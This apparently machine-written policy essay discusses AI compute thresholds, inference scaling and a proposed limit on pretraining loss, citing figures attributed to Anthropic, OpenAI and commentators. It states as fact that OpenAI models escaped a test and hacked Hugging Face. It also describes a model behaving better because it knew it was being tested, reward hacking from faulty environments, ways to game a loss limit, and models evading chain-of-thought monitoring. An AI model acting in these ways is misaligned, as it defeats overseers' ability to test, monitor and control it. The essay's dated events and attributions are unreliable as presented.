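Counting operations instead of hardware time makes reinforcement learning compute look small, as it did for Olmo 3. A developer who moves $10 million from pretraining to reinforcement learning will usually lower the number of operations counted under the law.

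### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish said that people overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. He said that "most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that advanced the frontier, were under 10^26 operations, many by a wide margin. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that he later clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning.

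The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of commercial models from prices and hardware, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more. It's unclear whether the figure includes synthetic data generation or the compute of any teacher model, both of which the EU would count, so a model could be under 10^26 by Anthropic's count but over it by the Commission's.

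The disclosure matters much more in the United States than in Europe, because a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations is at five times the EU's threshold but half of California's. If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26 operations, it is still a frontier developer under SB 53, but the requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to its models below that threshold.

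McCandlish wants lawmakers to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a training run. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026, it has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most competitors because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

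McCandlish also blames the 10^26 threshold for a gap in SB 53 that appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack. OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, then asked for a stronger version, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. A lower compute threshold might not have been enough to cover the hack, because the incidents that developers must report under SB 53 mostly involve death, injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

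backslashN sees a larger problem for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would make better algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier training needs less compute than its designers thought, more clusters are large enough, and a secret project is easier to hide. Nesov thinks this depends on where dangerous abilities begin. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since then save a factor of about three, so repeating it would still take about 10^26.

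Kaplan goes further than McCandlish. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its internal research. Compute would still be perhaps its most important resource, but much of it would go into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Under the EU's definition, compute used for synthetic data and reinforcement learning counts toward the total for the model it helps to train.

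### Compute that comes after training

None of these laws count inference compute, and Toby Ord objects to this omission. A training threshold makes sense if training determines what a model can do. Ord argues that inference scaling weakens this assumption, because a model below the threshold can perform like one above it when given enough inference compute. Caputo (2025) raised a similar concern in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* as the first reasoning models appeared, arguing that governments were writing rules that assumed larger pretraining runs lead to more advanced AI, while the leading companies were turning to other methods.

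Based on Epoch AI's exchange rate between training compute and sequential reasoning, a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26 by using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute. If its ordinary answers cost 1 cent each, answers using that much more compute would cost $1 to $10. That would be very expensive for a company with a million requests a day, but not for someone planning a single cyberattack. In AISI's security tests, leading models could complete much longer tasks when given a larger token budget, with no change in training compute.

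One reply is that inference compute can replace training compute only up to a point, because scores eventually level off and extra thinking can't supply missing facts. Training compute therefore still helps predict the limit of a model's capabilities, even if it no longer predicts how well the model performs at a given price.

Extra inference needs chips. Ord has pointed out that if powerful models are expensive to run, stolen or openly published weights are less useful to people without much hardware. Export controls and monitoring of large clusters would remain partly effective even if limits on single training runs became ineffective. But this protection weakens as the cost of a given ability falls.

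The EU also counts some inference compute toward its threshold. If a developer has a model reason at length, saves the best answers and trains the next model on them, the compute used to produce those answers counts as synthetic data generation. Inference compute is excluded only when the answers go solely to users. To account for that excluded compute, regulators could keep the threshold unchanged and require developers to test models at the largest inference budget a determined user could afford. The test results would then reflect inference scaling, and a model's regulatory status would not depend on how many people use it.

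### A limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 would base limits on a measure of the training run's result instead of its size. Developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. The proposal did not set a first limit, but Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

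OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November. At the 2026 rate of decline that Cotra and Denain calculated, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later and 0.68 after four months. Developers would have to agree on a limit quickly for it to apply before OpenAI reached that range.

Loss has an advantage over a compute threshold. If a better algorithm or better data lets a developer train an equally good base model with a tenth of the compute, its training compute may drop below 10^26 operations, but its loss stays the same. According to 机器之心, Pachocki also values loss because it summarises many abilities in one number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning starts. Loss may also provide warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

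Kaplan first objects that loss doesn't account for anything that comes after pretraining. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Ivanov measured the base-model loss of 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with a method that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and fitted Epoch AI's index to loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. On that basis, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

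The real effect could be smaller or larger. Developers who could no longer improve their base models would move researchers and compute into post-training, which might then advance faster than it did in Ivanov's data. But some open models probably improved by learning from the outputs of stronger closed models, and they would gain somewhat less from this if progress on closed models also slowed. Ivanov is not sure the result applies to the leading companies.

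### How to make a loss look worse

The second objection is that developers could easily manipulate the loss. A company under a limit would want its loss to look high. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let its data drift away from the format of the test text. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that such changes need not weaken the finished model. Customers wouldn't notice the higher loss, because they don't choose a model for its loss. A company could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about its results, and auditors could more easily catch the lie.

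Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so the first Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, however capable it is otherwise.

Honest developers also need a common unit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's tokenizer produces more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit on loss per token. OpenAI employees quickly said that this is easy to adjust for. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most alternatives, except by deliberate sabotage on a known test set.

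### The push toward reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining but not reinforcement learning will push companies toward a less safe approach, in which they do much more reinforcement learning on smaller, cheaper base models. They might even move next-word prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't apply.

The evidence comes from four Claude models that went through post-training in the same period. Anthropic ran an automated audit that scores misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better:

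| Model, from smallest to largest base | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most often aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only for the audit. The comparison varies the base model too, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer gives the same base model ten times as much reinforcement learning. It supports the claim that stronger base models respond better to alignment training more than the claim that extra reinforcement learning does harm.

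Kaplan bases the second claim on experience. Anthropic uses thousands of environments, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. This fits what DeepSeek and others found about reward hacking, but Anthropic hasn't published a measurement of how the risk grows with the amount of training.

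OpenAI wants a limit on pretraining partly because it found that models with lower loss can do more without written reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts the finding and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought on request. He argues that better pretraining also produces models that are better at monitoring others, though nobody has shown which effect is larger.

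### Loss alongside other measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. Developers can measure it before they start reinforcement learning, so a sharp fall can prompt tests months earlier than a capability index would. He would also track the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki's wording also allows for "other measurements", so the two disagree mainly about how much importance to give loss.

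Mowshowitz similarly argues that loss misses "at least half the picture" but that the trend within one company's models is still useful. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric for limits and urged other companies to publish theirs.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, rejects limits on what models can do, because a company waiting below a limit would keep finding better algorithms, and the pause could end abruptly if a competitor stole them. He would rather cap the compute that companies may use, or make them wait before using a new model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a version of this waiting period, in which a company would hold back a newly trained model from its own AI research for a number of days while evaluators examine it. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedding outside evaluators, with access similar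 to an employee's, who could test such models before release. They could run a model with a high inference budget after all of its reinforcement learning, and neither a compute total nor a pretraining loss can substitute for that test.
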